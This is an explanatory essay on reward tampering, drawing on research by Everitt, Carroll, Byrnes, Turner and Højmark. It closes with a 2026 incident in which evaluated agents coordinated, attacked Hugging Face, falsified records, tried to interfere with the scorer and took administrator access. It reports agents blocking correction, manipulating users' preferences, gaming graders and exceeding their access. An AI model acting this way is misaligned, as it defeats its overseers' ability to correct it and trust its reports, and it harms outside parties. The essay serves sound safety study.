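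Designers make mistakes, so they sometimes need to change a reward function. Suppose that an engineer is going to press the switch after the third step, unless the robot spends its first three steps blocking the way. The robot's options now look like this:

| How the robot judges plans | Press the switch at once | Make coffee and let the engineer press it | Block the engineer, then make coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
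| By whichever function is in force | 90 | 73 | 7 |
| By its present function, foreseeing that it will stop making coffee | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| By its present function, as if it would always go on making coffee | 9 | 10 | 7 |

A robot that foresees its own change of behaviour blocks the engineer, because doing so gets it seven steps of coffee instead of three. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time inconsistency, a tendency to pursue different aims at different times. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep its present aims whatever happened to its reward function, so it neither presses the switch nor resists the engineer. It wrongly expects ten steps of coffee, when it will stop after three, and this mistake makes it easy for the engineer to correct.

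A TI-ignoring agent also does little to protect its reward function from accidents. In the table, it avoids the switch only because pressing it takes a step that it could have used to make coffee. If pressing took no time, the agent would be indifferent to pressing it. The better design therefore depends on whether a designer worries more about damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

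Everitt and colleagues study a similar choice in a small simulated grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the function directly. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly makes both objects rewarding and collects everything. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. If nobody could change the reward function, every agent would collect rocks.

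Another approach treats corrections as evidence about what people want. The agent has no stored reward function to protect. It tries to satisfy a preference it is unsure about, so it visits the user as soon as it can to learn more. But it may seek evidence in harmful ways, such as forcing a person to answer questions. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it a poor idea of how people express their wishes.

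All these results depend on assumptions that may be false. One is that a reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If people can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Judging plans by the present reward function also leaves that function's inputs open to tampering. The robot may still tape a picture over its camera, because its present function bases reward on what the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that has just covered its camera has good reason to believe that no coffee is being made. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can get reward by entering a state that the function wrongly scores as success.

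Everitt and colleagues show that designers can combine these methods so that, under the paper's assumptions, neither kind of tampering serves the agent's aims. Their argument is mathematical and uses toy examples, and they leave developing it into practical training methods to later work. The argument also does not help a designer decide what to reward.

### When the reward comes from a person

If people's judgements supply an agent's reward, the agent can get more reward by changing those people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The changing rewards in its model belong to human users, so the model doesn't cover whether an agent's own reward system rewires itself, but it does apply to any system that learns its reward from its users.

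The model adds one quantity, θ, to the usual description of a reinforcement learner. It represents everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the learner's actions can change both the outside world and θ, so the same person can give the same event a high reward today and a low one next month.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would rate each showing at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at 100. Suppose that the system shows him ten. The total depends on which Bob does the judging:

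| Whose preferences count | Total for ten showings |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the moment of each showing | 800 |
| Bob's at the beginning | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 |

Roughly, an objective gives the system an incentive to influence a person if its best policy changes how that person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing. Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that moment creates this incentive. For any run longer than two steps, the best policy is to always show him conspiracy theories, because his later approval outweighs his first complaint. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since they count each click when it happens.

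Counting only Bob's final preferences has the same fault. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her later satisfaction could soothe her worries about her health until she was truly satisfied with fast food, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

Judging everything by a person's original preferences is the closest equivalent to a fixed reward function. It protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns what he likes, the system will keep showing them to him, even though he would have returned to his earlier views if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and may then encourage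 those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. One objective rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, so in many situations the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead can remove some incentives to influence people, because changing a person lowers reward at first and raises it only later, but it can also create other incentives to influence them.

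We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. The same figures could describe a shy person who hates the first party and then comes to love company, and many people would welcome that influence. Treating θ as part of a larger state and calling the reward function fixed doesn't help either, since somebody still has to decide whether the system may move a person from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

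### People who protect their values from reward

Steven Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". His reward system would probably respond strongly to nicotine, and his brain would then learn to want it. That learning hasn't happened because he has never smoked, and he acts on his present values to prevent it.

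Some people take naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors and so makes heroin or alcohol less rewarding. This is a form of reward tampering, but it lowers reward. A person who takes it wants to stay sober more than they want the reward their brain would deliver.

Neither case proves that learned values have become independent of reward. Someone may expect addiction to bring illness, poverty and shame, all of which inborn drives probably punish, so staying sober could be the plan with the most reward in the long run. Another of Byrnes's examples is harder to explain this way. A man is partway through a long, successful campaign to prevent nuclear war when somebody offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because, once content, he would abandon the campaign. The drug promises more reward, but he judges the offer by what he wants now,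 like the robot that won't press the switch.

Byrnes expects capable AI systems to protect their values in the same way by default, at least if they care about the distant future. They might also have more direct methods, such as changing their own learning rate, since editing code is much easier than brain surgery. This is good news if the values are the ones the designers wanted, but otherwise it prevents anybody from correcting them.

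He does not think it inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want and describe themselves as older and wiser, though a cynic might reply that they had no choice. An AI system could likewise have other desires that lead it to accept correction. The human examples show that an agent can resist a reward it has never had, but not that designers can choose which values lead it to do so.

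### When to stop updating an agent's values

An agent that chooses actions by their learned values, instead of working out the consequences of a plan, may avoid the switch only because it has never pressed it. Suppose the robot has learned a value of 10 for making coffee, and its value for pressing the switch is still 0. One day it bumps into the switch and receives a reward of 90. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value for pressing the switch rises to 45, and from then on it prefers the switch to coffee.

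If engineers had turned off the robot's value learning the day before, it would have gone on making coffee. But if they had stopped the learning much earlier, when the robot had learned only to like carrying cups about, it might have carried cups for ever. Byrnes describes this as a trade-off between "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" an agent's desires. Too much learning fits the agent's values to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits every flaw, including any chance to tamper. If learning stops too early, the agent keeps values that are only partly formed.

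Byrnes does not believe that stopping training early will work. In ordinary machine learning, early stopping helps because a network tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the quirks of its data. An AI system may not learn values in that order. It might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it. Stopping early would then leave it having learned only to avoid getting caught.

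Byrnes is more hopeful about stopping only some updates. He would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a cup of bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody ever found out. By contrast, an AI system that loses reward only when engineers catch it breaking a rule will learn that it benefits from breaking rules undetected. Byrnes suggests that the human brain has a detector for the presence of other people, which learns only when somebody is there. At other times the detector keeps working without learning, so the thought of suffering aliens still feels bad, and years of opportunities to do harm in secret do not wear that feeling away. This is a hypothesis, and he calls his own account of it oversimplified.

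Stopping updates makes an agent's final values depend on what it happened to learn first, so they are hard to predict. A larger problem is that the agent's ideas change as it learns about the world. For example, engineers might find the concept of human flourishing inside a network and make it permanently desirable. New technology could then produce situations that fit some parts of the concept and violate others. A person would think such a case over and consult their own moral feelings. Byrnes fears that an AI system without comparable feelings would extend the concept in ways that people would find plainly wrong.

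A reader of Byrnes's essay replied that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. The reader also doubted that inborn feelings explain so much of human morality, since people lived alongside slavery for most of history with few objections. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in the essay. He thinks models do well on strange scenarios because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios are less unfamiliar than they look.

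He offers no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". But engineers who stop the updates too early can restart them, provided that the agent does not resist. If they stop too late, the agent may already control its reward. Self-graded training was more stable once its grader stopped learning, which is mildly encouraging, but that grader only had to remember answers to mathematics problems.

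### Whether a trained agent seeks reward

The robot that earns 90 points by pressing the switch is maximising the reward it will receive. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training need not produce an agent like that. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A robot that gets reward for making coffee may learn to pursue coffee, a busy kitchen, or some goal with no obvious name. It will pursue reward itself only if training has strengthened computations about reward.

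By Turner's argument, a robot that wants coffee and understands what the switch does has a good reason to leave it alone. The calculation that favours the switch applies to one possible kind of agent, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces it. Some agents may still seek reward. An AI system that practises on thousands of different tasks may learn to work out what the grader rewards, because that helps with every task and not just with making coffee.

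Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the AI company OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leaders, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swap the two styles.

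If the first copy then uses the first style 80 per cent of the time and the second copy uses it 30 per cent of the time, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference. Unless the test sets the grader against another authority, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style merely because it had been trained on a lot of text about it or inferred that users liked it too.

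The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed near zero throughout when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training had not simply made the model more obedient. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or rewarding finishing the task.

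As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. One had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed far less in another model, which apparently had a weaker tendency to cheat.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that cares what its grader rewards. That weakens any general reassurance drawn from Turner's argument but does not refute the argument. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Their results also come from one training run without safety training. Finally, a model that does what its grader rewards may never try to change the grader.

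### What agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents tried to interfere with a grader. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards turned off. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that these agents' main motive was to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

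The agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task within hours, without solving it. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to change the programs they were supposed to attack, falsify the record, and interfere with the scoring. The first two would have given the scorer false inputs, while the third would have tampered with the reward function. METR found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the records it examined.

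The agents had misunderstood their grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer, so this effort did not raise their scores. An agent's attempts to tamper therefore depend on how it believes its reward process works, and that belief may be wrong.

A score in a test is not reward unless the agent learns from it. The incident shows what the agents had already come to pursue. OpenAI traces part of this to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The reward function did not have to change for this to happen. It rewarded a correct copy, and the agent learned that breaking into things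 can be a good way to get one.

Other causes contributed. OpenAI's technical report states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents were working on problems that may have had no legitimate solution, and their training had made them reluctant to give up. The tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Because the conditions were unusual, the incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour, though it is strong evidence that current agents can conceive of tampering with a grader and work on it together for days.

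In a later episode, on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's research computers. OpenAI reports that some of them used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and that they reached credentials for other internal systems. An agent with such access might be able to rewrite a reward function stored on the same computers, even if the training program never changed it.

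The falsified records had little effect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that agents did change some logs they could reach, but these were not the source of the records. In this case, then, a barrier between the agents and the records worked regardless of what the agents wanted. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them.
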